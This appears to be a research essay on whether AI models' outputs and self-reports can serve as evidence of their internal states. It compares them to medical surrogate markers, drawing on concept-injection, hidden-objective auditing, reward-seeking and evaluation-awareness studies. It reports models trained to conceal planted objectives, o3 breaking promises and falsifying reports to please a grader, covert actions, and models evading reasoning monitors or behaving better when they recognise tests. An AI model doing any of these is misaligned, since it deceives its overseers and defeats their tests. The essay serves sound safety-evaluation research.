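The most direct way to separate imitation from feeling would be to train a model on text that never mentions consciousness. Sam Altman has attributed this idea to his OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) discusses it and suggests WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, as a possible test case. WikiBERT would be unsuitable because Wikipedia describes pain, emotion and consciousness at length. Even a properly filtered model would give one-sided evidence. Imitation would be a poor explanation if the model began to describe experiences of its own, but a model that never did so might still have experiences and lack the words for them.

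A model's denials are no more reliable than its claims, because developers can train a model to deny having feelings. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often described subjective experience when a prompt told them to focus on their own focusing, but denied it under other prompts. The study suggests that a direct mention of consciousness triggers a trained disclaimer.

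Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked open models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters more than a hundred questions about consciousness. They then applied three kinds of classifier to the models' activations to look for signs that the models represented their own answers as false. The models consistently denied being sentient, and the classifiers found no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. This is useful evidence against a hidden belief in their own sentience, but it does not settle whether the models are sentient, because the training that taught a model to deny having feelings could also have taught it to represent the denial as true.

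## Changing the internal state to test the readout

Adjusting for a shared cause works only if researchers have thought of it and measured it well. A researcher can avoid this problem by tossing a coin to decide whether to change the hidden state. The decision then doesn't depend on anything that normally causes that state, including causes nobody has thought of. If the readout varies with the coin toss, the hidden state affects the readout. In the earlier numerical model, lowering the kidney score changed the retinal score only if the kidney affected the eye. Doctors could not scar healthy kidneys to test this, but anyone with a language model's weights can alter its activations for a single reply and then run it unaltered.

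Researchers can also change the readout and check whether the hidden state changes too. This matters whenever a developer trains a model until it behaves well in tests. The same question arose in the enalapril and losartan trial, where retinopathy slowed without any detectable benefit to the kidney tissue.

### Concept injection

In concept injection, researchers add the pattern that represents a known concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes such experiments on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. To find the pattern for "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. The injection replaces the model's activations at one layer, *a*, with *a + s·v*, where *v*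 is the resulting list of numbers and *s* is the strength of the injection.

During the test, a researcher tells the model that someone may inject a "thought" into its activations, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. In the version of the prompt printed in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the researcher also says that half of the trials are controls. Lindsey used another model to judge the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, and then named the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already written the concept could work out the answer from its own text. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and then changed its answer to yes.

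At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected thought in about 20 per cent of trials. None of the released models reported a thought in 100 control trials, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. A successful report therefore multiplies the odds of an injection by about seven or more, while a denial barely lowers them. Proliferative retinopathy was similar as a sign of diabetic nephropathy, in that its presence was much more informative than its absence.

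Lindsey tested whether injection simply makes a model answer yes to everything by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Opus 4.1 answered yes no more often than without injection. The injected pattern might also make the model more likely to mention the concept, and claiming to detect a thought would be an easy way to do so. Lindsey gave the model another way by inviting it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18 per cent.

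Another experiment changed the activations but not the text. Lindsey forced an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply, and the model then called the word an accident. If Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations that preceded the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The difference must have come from the activations. A model's account of its intentions can therefore depend on its internal state and still be wrong, since Lindsey had supplied the word both times.

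The results also depend heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 42 per cent of 50 trials with an injection, compared with 20 per cent without one. Only two of the 50 replies seemed to reflect the injected concept. Lindsey acknowledges that injection puts a model in a condition unlike those in training or use. An intention to deceive may look nothing like the pattern for "dust", so these results give little reason to expect that a model could report such an intention.

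### Replications and false positives

In smaller models, the bias towards yes can explain the whole effect. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the question about injected thoughts with factual questions such as "Is the Moon made of green cheese?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injection raised the score for "yes" by almost the same amount on both kinds of question (correlation 0.999). Without the factual questions, this general bias would have looked like introspection.

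Larger open models do better. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts in a Qwen and a Llama model and found that both detected a substantial share of the injections, with no false positives in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Injection made "yes" less likely relative to "no" on unrelated control questions, so a general bias toward "yes" cannot explain the result. But the models often named the wrong concept, giving common words such as "apple" and "dog", so their reports were better evidence that something had changed than of which concept had been injected.

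*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses a measure from the psychology of perception that separates sensitivity from a general readiness to say yes:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-positive rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A model that outputs "yes" in 60 per cent of both injection and control trials has a d′ of 0. A detection rate of 20 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent give a d′ of about 1.5.

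*Latent Introspection* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the directions in a model's activations associated with refusing requests. Detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. After the removal, d′ was 1.8. If the true false-positive rate beforehand was one in 1,000, which a few hundred control trials could easily miss, d′ was already about 1.9. Removing the refusal directions may therefore have made the model more likely to say yes overall without making it more sensitive, much as a new threshold corrected the model that always answered YES to logic questions.

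Training can produce much higher scores. *Steering Awareness* (2025) found that even models much smaller than Claude can learn to detect such changes reliably. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* measured a d′ of 5.15 for a model trained this way, using patterns absent from its training. However, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that such training may install a mechanism for this one task, so a high score does not show that untrained models can introspect.

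*Can LLMs Introspect?* also accepts that some untrained models detect injections but questions what they are detecting. Models cannot reliably tell a change to their activations from a manipulation of their input text, so they may be responding to irregularity in general, without representing anything about their own state. Lindsey has some evidence against the simplest version of this objection. Claude models could copy out a sentence and also name a concept injected while they were reading it. This suggests that the injection did not merely act like extra text, but it does not show that the models knew where the concept came from.

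Results from one model also do not always hold for another. *Latent Introspection* gave two open models a document about introspection. The document lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent but raised Qwen-32B's. An evaluator who calibrated the test on one model could be badly wrong about the other.

### Models with planted objectives

An injection lasts for one reply, but researchers can also train a lasting objective into a model and ask auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that scored its answers, and not to confess to doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams who did not know the objective discovered it. This shows that an audit can work, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate how often audits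 succeed.

Asking a model directly can miss a real objective or produce a false confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) used an open copy of the Marks model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. The copy admitted exploiting the scoring errors in 0 per cent of baseline tests. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, which had no planted objective. It answered four of them with false confessions, including one that it had a hidden objective. The two studies used different questions, so their rates are not directly comparable. But an auditor who relied on confessions alone could have cleared the altered model and accused the ordinary one.

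Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two methods to train the models not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. When the agent could only converse with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0 per cent.

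Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, which had learned it from examples and had been trained more strongly not to confess. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in the easiest group but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points in the hardest.

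These figures do not include a false-positive rate, because an investigation counted as a success if any one of the ten guesses was right. One result suggests that false positives would be a problem. When the agent could steer models towards honesty by changing their activations, its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent, partly because the steered models often reported faults they did not have.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas an objective that develops over a long training run might be spread more widely. The large difference between their groups of models is a good reason not to apply any of these success rates to a natural objective.

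### Separating motives that produce the same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to score well behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these motives by teaching models that what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers want.

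They avoided stating the conflict in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise it as a test. Instead they trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each side wanted and never showed a model acting on it. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary tasks and calculated:

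gap = rate of the style when the grader wants it − rate of the style when users want it

If the first copy uses the style in 90 per cent of tasks and the second in 20 per cent, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both the grader and users would have a gap of zero. Devbunova's experiment used the same logic, varying the purpose and format of prompts independently.

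Teaching models only one preference did not work, because they assumed that others shared it. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that European law required a certain style. It adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must support the law.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap identified the right target in every case. On the other three sets of tasks, the method did not fully recover the target of the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and the model did lean more towards users than the original model did.

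They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law grew during training, while the gaps between those three changed little. The grader's gap clearly grew in two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed in the other two.

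Another experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing its task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

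When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, its odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled in the early version and rose 68-fold in the late one. Anyone who tested the late version only under the second belief would see a 9 per cent rate of broken promises, which would look like honesty. A separate test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, gave a similar pattern.

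The researchers did not plant this tendency in o3, which answers part of the objection to planted objectives. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in one, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 in the other, compared with 2.

The beliefs are still artificial, and training on the documents produces a new model that may differ from the original in other ways. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent in general. Better recall of the documents could also widen the gap in later versions, but the researchers found that this did not adequately explain the trend. The evidence covers one training run and mostly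 short tasks, so the trend may not hold for other models.

### Steering evaluation awareness

Researchers can use the same kind of intervention to change whether a model treats a conversation as a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts to find a direction in the activations. One prompt in each pair introduced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. A probe based on this direction separated tests from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. However, the comparison was again between benchmark questions and ordinary chats, so format may explain some of the separation.

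The probe's scores seemed almost unrelated to the models' replies. On 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies showed no sign of evaluation awareness. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the awareness visible in the reply was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no better than for a random direction. But when the researchers steered four of the models towards the evaluation side, visible awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

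These results are compatible because when nearly every reply scores zero, the probe has little variation to predict, even if a strong enough push along the probe's direction would change the reply. Steering can therefore reveal a causal link that a correlation does not show.

The link may be less interesting than it looks, because the direction came partly from the words "AI evaluator". Steering along it could make a model write about evaluators without changing whether it treats the conversation as a test. The intervention is also large, since at full strength the added pattern is as big as the model's average activations. At some combinations of strength and layer, Qwen3-32B returned empty replies. The researchers excluded those, but the remaining replies could have milder damage.

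Steering is more informative when it changes what a model does. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, whose internal representation of graders grew stronger during training, although nobody had planted it. When researchers steered against this representation, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. General damage could also lower the reward, so the change in behaviour is the better evidence that the model was using this information.

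### When training improves the score

Training can change a model's output without a matching change in its activations. In Olmo 3 32B, replies with at least a weak sign of evaluation awareness rose from 3.4 per cent after the first stage of fine-tuning to 6.1 per cent after the last. Heidari and colleagues found that over the same stages the internal direction hardly moved and the probe worked about equally well. The last stage taught the model to reason at length, which may have given it more text in which to mention a test. Someone relying on the replies would have concluded that awareness had nearly doubled.

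A safety score can improve for a similar reason. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of tasks it treats as real and 2 per cent of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 30 per cent of tests, its measured misbehaviour rate is 14.6 per cent. If training raises recognition to 90 per cent and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 3.8 per cent, although the model behaves as before in real use. To detect this, researchers can suppress the model's awareness of being tested and repeat the test. If the rate returns to 20 per cent, the improvement came entirely from that awareness.

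Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, examined this possibility after training o3 to follow written rules against deception. In their tests, the rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. They also found causal evidence that the model took fewer covert actions when it was aware of being tested and more when it was unaware, so they could not rule out that awareness produced part of the improvement. Højmark and colleagues add that the training carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

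In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Apollo Research found higher rates of evaluation awareness in its separate tests of GPT-6 Astra. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI accepts that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

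The situation had not improved by November 2026. The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. In the numerical example, equal scores with higher awareness would mean worse behaviour in real use. But this holds only if awareness reduces misbehaviour in the tests concerned, which a rise in awareness alone does not establish. Suppressing awareness in both models and repeating the tests would give a more direct answer, provided that steering of the same size in random directions did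 not have the same effect. Outside evaluators would need access to the models' activations to do this.

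## Which parts of the medical reasoning carry over to language models

Most outside evaluators see only a model's outputs, as most doctors see only the photograph. It is tempting to argue that because images of small vessels reveal something about hidden organs, outputs must reveal something about activations. A more useful argument lists the conditions that make the medical inference work, so that each can be tested for models:

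1. A mechanism links the readout to the hidden state.
2. The link holds in the population where people will use the readout.
3. Nobody has changed the readout independently of the hidden state.
4. Researchers can check some cases against a reference standard.
5. Researchers have defined the hidden state well enough to check it.

The Surrogate Science Project, which studies stand-ins for outcomes that are hard to measure, already lists two AI safety practices as surrogacy problems: judging safety methods on models with planted behaviours, and treating a model's written reasoning as a guide to its internal computation. But the work it features, such as Narayan's (2024) plan in *ATHENA deck 2024*, concerns biomarkers and drug development, so the details for AI remain to be worked out.

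### A mechanism from activations to text

In diabetes, researchers can see under a microscope how high glucose injures capillaries in both the eye and the kidney. The link between a language model's words and its internal states is more direct in one respect, because the model computes every word from its activations, but this doesn't mean the words describe those activations accurately.

The problem is clearest for chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. For example, a prompt may contain a hint that the answer is B, and the model may pick B without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) discusses the objection that such text may be a rationalisation, shaped by the prompt and by how people usually write explanations.

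The best reply is that a model has to write out its reasoning when a task is hard enough, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence for this. For example, a model that cannot multiply two long numbers in one pass has to write down the intermediate results and read them back, so the text is a cause of the answer. But this reply applies only to plans that require a lot of reasoning. Leaving an awkward fact out of a summary requires very little, so a model could do it without first writing anything revealing.

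The required strength of the link also depends on the claim. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a distinction between reasoning that mirrors the internal computation and reasoning that merely correlates with dangerous behaviour. Someone monitoring a model for misbehaviour needs only the correlation, just as a doctor can use a retinal photograph even though it shows no capillaries. *Measuring AI Reasoning* similarly treats imperfect faithfulness as something to measure and improve. It notes that under many tests, reasoning is classed as unfaithful if it omits any cue that affected the answer, and that measured faithfulness can be much higher under other criteria. But a developer who uses the reasoning as a surrogate, to judge whether training has made a model safer, needs more than a correlation.

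### From one model to the next

The accuracy of retinopathy as a sign of diabetic nephropathy varied widely between studies, even though all the patients had the same kind of kidney. Researchers have less basis for generalising from one language model to another. Sühr and colleagues point out that a public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many derived from very few originals. Researchers haven't agreed whether to treat a model as an individual or a population, so nobody can say what a representative sample of models would be.

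Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues measured how well findings transfer between 11 models from four families in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026). They gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer. They then deleted one sentence at a time to see how much each model had relied on it. For the typical pair of models, one model's preferences accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the other's preferences, but its reliance on particular sentences accounted for only 45 per cent of the variation in the other's reliance.

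The models' answers agreed partly because the correct answer influenced both. Agreement between Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o was 66 per cent over all questions, but 42 and 35 per cent when Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by their correct answer. The difference between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons also narrowed under this kind of comparison, and it reversed when both models were right. The safest conclusion is that agreement on answers exaggerates how alike two models are.

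Attention patterns, an internal measurement of how much weight a model gives each part of its input, were very similar across the open models (median r² 0.90), but they accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in how much another model relied on each sentence. The Claude and GPT-5 families were left out because their developers do not release the necessary probabilities.

Some hidden states found in one model may not exist in another. Researchers first saw emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, where training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code led to misbehaviour in unrelated areas. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026).

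An evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting a claim to one version of one model. The relevant population is then the conversations that version will have, and the evaluator can sample thousands of them and run each one repeatedly. A doctor cannot validate a retinal photograph in this way on the patient who needs the diagnosis. However, the sample must resemble real use, because a probe for evaluation awareness could be responding only to the format of the prompts.

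The evidence also expires when the developer replaces the model. Medicine has a partial precedent, because laboratories replace their tests too. Duke University's *Preliminary Policy Roadmap Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026) includes proposals on "bridging", the evidence needed to carry a biomarker's validation over when the technology or its use changes. For models, a bridging study could apply the condition that Sühr and colleagues set for comparing people with models, which psychologists call measurement invariance:

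F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test score, ξ is the hidden state and g is the group, in this case the new model. The equation holds only if, at any given level y of the hidden state, the new model produces the same distribution of scores as the old one. Sühr and colleagues warn that researchers cannot take this for granted even between language models. Checking it requires some way to know y.

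### Outputs that training has shaped

Treatment can make a retina look healthier than it is, even though a retina has no incentive to look healthy. After injections into the eye, a photograph can become an unreliable guide even to the retina's own blood supply. *Time to Call into Question the Fundus-based Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a study in which the retinopathy score improved in 61 per cent of eyes after three injections, although no closed vessels had reopened. *Ultra-Wide-Field Fluorescein Angiography Assessment of Non-Perfusion in Patients with Diabetic Retinopathy* also found no improvement in blood supply after a year of injections, but it cites a small retrospective study that reported improvement in 12 of 16 eyes. *Optical Coherence Tomography Angiography in Retinal Vascular Disorders* advises doctors to closely monitor eyes that look better, especially if the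 injections stop.

The most serious difference from the medical case is that a doctor can ask which patients have had injections, whereas developers have trained practically every commercial language model on its outputs, and the same training shapes every copy. Training strengthens whatever earns a higher score, which may be the tendency the developer cares about or only the way the model writes. It can therefore change the writing without changing the tendency, even if the model has no intent to deceive.

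Even choosing between finished models has this effect. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions whose test scores are S = H + e, where H is true honesty and e is everything else that affects the score. H and e are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-scoring version will be about 3.5 points above average on the test but only 1.8 points above average in honesty, so half of its apparent advantage is real. If the developer trains on the score directly and e is easier to change than H, the real share could be much smaller.

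An automatic judge can even reverse a result, as Schultzberg (2026) shows in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*. For example, a judge might pass 90 per cent of good replies and 10 per cent of bad ones. A model whose replies are good 70 per cent of the time then scores 66 per cent. After further training, only 65 per cent of its replies are good, but the bad ones sound more confident and the judge passes 30 per cent of them. The score rises to 69 per cent although the replies have got worse, and running more test questions would reduce the margin of error without correcting the mistake.

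Developers have two good ways to respond. They can keep some outputs out of the reward, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends that they consider how their decisions affect whether a model can be monitored through its written reasoning. They can also save versions of the model from different stages of training and measure whether the link between output and hidden state has weakened, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose a set of tests for tracking the monitorability of written reasoning, and warn that it may not survive different training methods or larger models.

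Neither reply fully restores the condition that holds in medicine. Rewarding only the final answer still changes the weights that produce the reasoning, so the reasoning can change too. Outside evaluators also can't see what a developer rewarded, so they should assume that training has influenced the readout until the developer shows otherwise.

### What to check an output test against

Medical researchers often skip the checks their field recommends. RAPS reports an analysis of 37 surrogate markers used as main endpoints in trials for chronic diseases. For 22 of them, no meta-analysis linked a treatment's effect on the marker to its effect on a clinical outcome. Researchers could still do those analyses, because the clinical outcomes can be measured. It is less clear what the equivalent check would be for language models. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* states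 that researchers can't directly measure whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to its internal computation, because nobody can fully interpret that computation.

Some researchers build a simpler network that imitates a language model and study that instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that two networks can produce the same output by different internal methods. Failing to find a mechanism for deception in the imitation would be weak evidence that the original lacks one.

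Planted behaviours are the best available reference standard, and a better one than any biopsy, because researchers know which behaviour they trained into a model and can compare that model with an otherwise similar one that lacks it. But planting a behaviour can damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that researchers should check that the behaviour is present, that the model is still generally capable, and that its text and activations still look natural. By their count, neither the audit by Marks and colleagues nor AuditBench reported more than the first of these checks.

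One study re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. On a test of conversation, these models scored 86 per cent as well as the original model. On a measure of how natural their reasoning looked, they scored 47 per cent. Teaching the same rules by a different method, which trained the model to prefer one response over another, largely restored both scores.

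The damage affected what auditors could find. In a second set of 19 models, a tool that translates intermediate activations into words revealed the planted behaviour better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A study of damaged models could therefore make this tool look worse than it is. But some training methods left obvious traces of the planted topic in the activations, which would make other tools look better than they are. Planted behaviours can validate an output test for similar planted behaviours, but not yet one for tendencies that arise on their own.

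### Lesions, beliefs and intentions

Pathologists share written criteria for grading diabetic nephropathy, but nobody has comparable criteria for deciding whether a model has an intention or a belief. Class IV nephropathy, for example, requires complete scarring in more than half of the glomeruli. In *Value of adding the renal pathological score*, three pathologists graded each biopsy and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus.

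Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) offer a framework for such cases in *Measurement to Meaning*. They distinguish a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, from a construct, which they can't. Accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. A claim about a construct needs evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test measures what it is intended to measure. The parts of the test should relate to each other as the theory predicts, and its scores should agree with other measures of the same construct but not with measures of different ones. A test of deception should agree with other tests of deception and shouldn't simply track general capability, as TruthfulQA scores largely did.

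Agreement between tests can be circular, however. Sühr and colleagues imagine a new benchmark of machine intelligence whose scores match those of existing ones, but all of them might be measuring how much computation went into training. They also compare giving a model a human psychological test to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

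One reply is that doctors had to construct their definitions too. In the study *Polar vasculosis is associated with better kidney outcome in type 2 diabetes*, researchers needed more than two years of meetings to agree on how to define and score kidney lesions. Disputes continue. *Diabetic kidney disease* describes disagreement over whether a Japanese staging system applies the name diabetic nephropathy too widely, and Qi, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Differential Diagnosis of Diabetic Nephropathy*, report controversies about the tissue classes themselves. Espinel and colleagues judge a classification by whether different doctors can reproduce it and whether it predicts patients' outcomes. Researchers could judge a definition of belief in models in the same way. But AI researchers don't yet agree on what to examine, while pathologists who disagreed about a scar's name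 could still examine the same scar.

The more practical reply is to make a narrower claim. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Results from the same science exam may support a claim about answering multiple-choice questions but not one about reasoning in general. Likewise, Højmark and colleagues could measure how much a model's behaviour changed with what it had learned about its grader, without deciding whether the model wanted a reward. The drawback is that people care about a model's intentions because intentions should predict what it will do in new situations, and a measured change in one set of tasks doesn't establish how it will behave in others.

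### What a validation report would contain

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces the framework to three questions: what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. A report on an output test would need to answer them in enough detail that another evaluator could disagree with the answers. The table sketches such a report for a simple test that asks a coding model whether the current conversation is an evaluation.

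| Part of the report | What it would contain in this example |
|---|---|
| Claim and use | One named version of the model, used for coding; a NO means that it is not treating the conversation as an evaluation |
| Hidden state | A criterion for "treating as an evaluation", such as a change in behaviour when researchers suppress the model's internal representation of tests |
| Reference standard | Results of that suppression, with random changes of equal size as a control, and how well repeated measurements agree |
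| Sample | Evaluations and real coding sessions, each in both formats, none of them used to develop the test |
| Accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity at a threshold fixed beforehand, with confidence intervals |
| Added value | Improvement over a classifier that sees only the text of the prompt |
| Training history | Whether the developer rewarded answers to this or similar questions, and results from before and after that training |
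| Planted cases | Detection rates for several ways of planting awareness, with checks for damage to the models |
| Expiry | Which changes to the model, its instructions or its use require a bridging study |

The report should also give predictive values for the intended setting. Suppose the question has a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. If the model treats 10 per cent of conversations as evaluations, about 4 per cent of the NO answers will be wrong. In artificial tests where it treats 80 per cent of conversations as evaluations, about 63 per cent of the NO answers will be wrong.

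If a developer wants to use a test to decide which changes to release, the report would have to compare the effects of many past changes on the test with their effects in real use. Accuracy on individual conversations is not enough. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proves that a readout can meet Prentice's conditions within every experiment and still not predict which changes will help users. Noise in both measurements can make a strong link look weak. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the test account for 60 per cent of the variation in the effects on users, but the figure calculated from the noisy measurements is only 24 per cent.

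The link between the test and the outcome may also actually be weak. Schultzberg applied the method to 183 changes from an archive of experiments by the website Upworthy. The measurements were precise, but the test predicted outcomes so poorly that, under the method's rule, every change still needed an experiment on users.

Validation before release also can't reveal later drift. If a developer releases every change that passes the test without measuring its effects in a controlled comparison, the test can stop predicting those effects without anyone noticing. Schultzberg proposes running the full experiment on a random sample of the passing changes. For a safety test, this would mean applying the expensive reference standard to a random sample of the models or conversations that passed.
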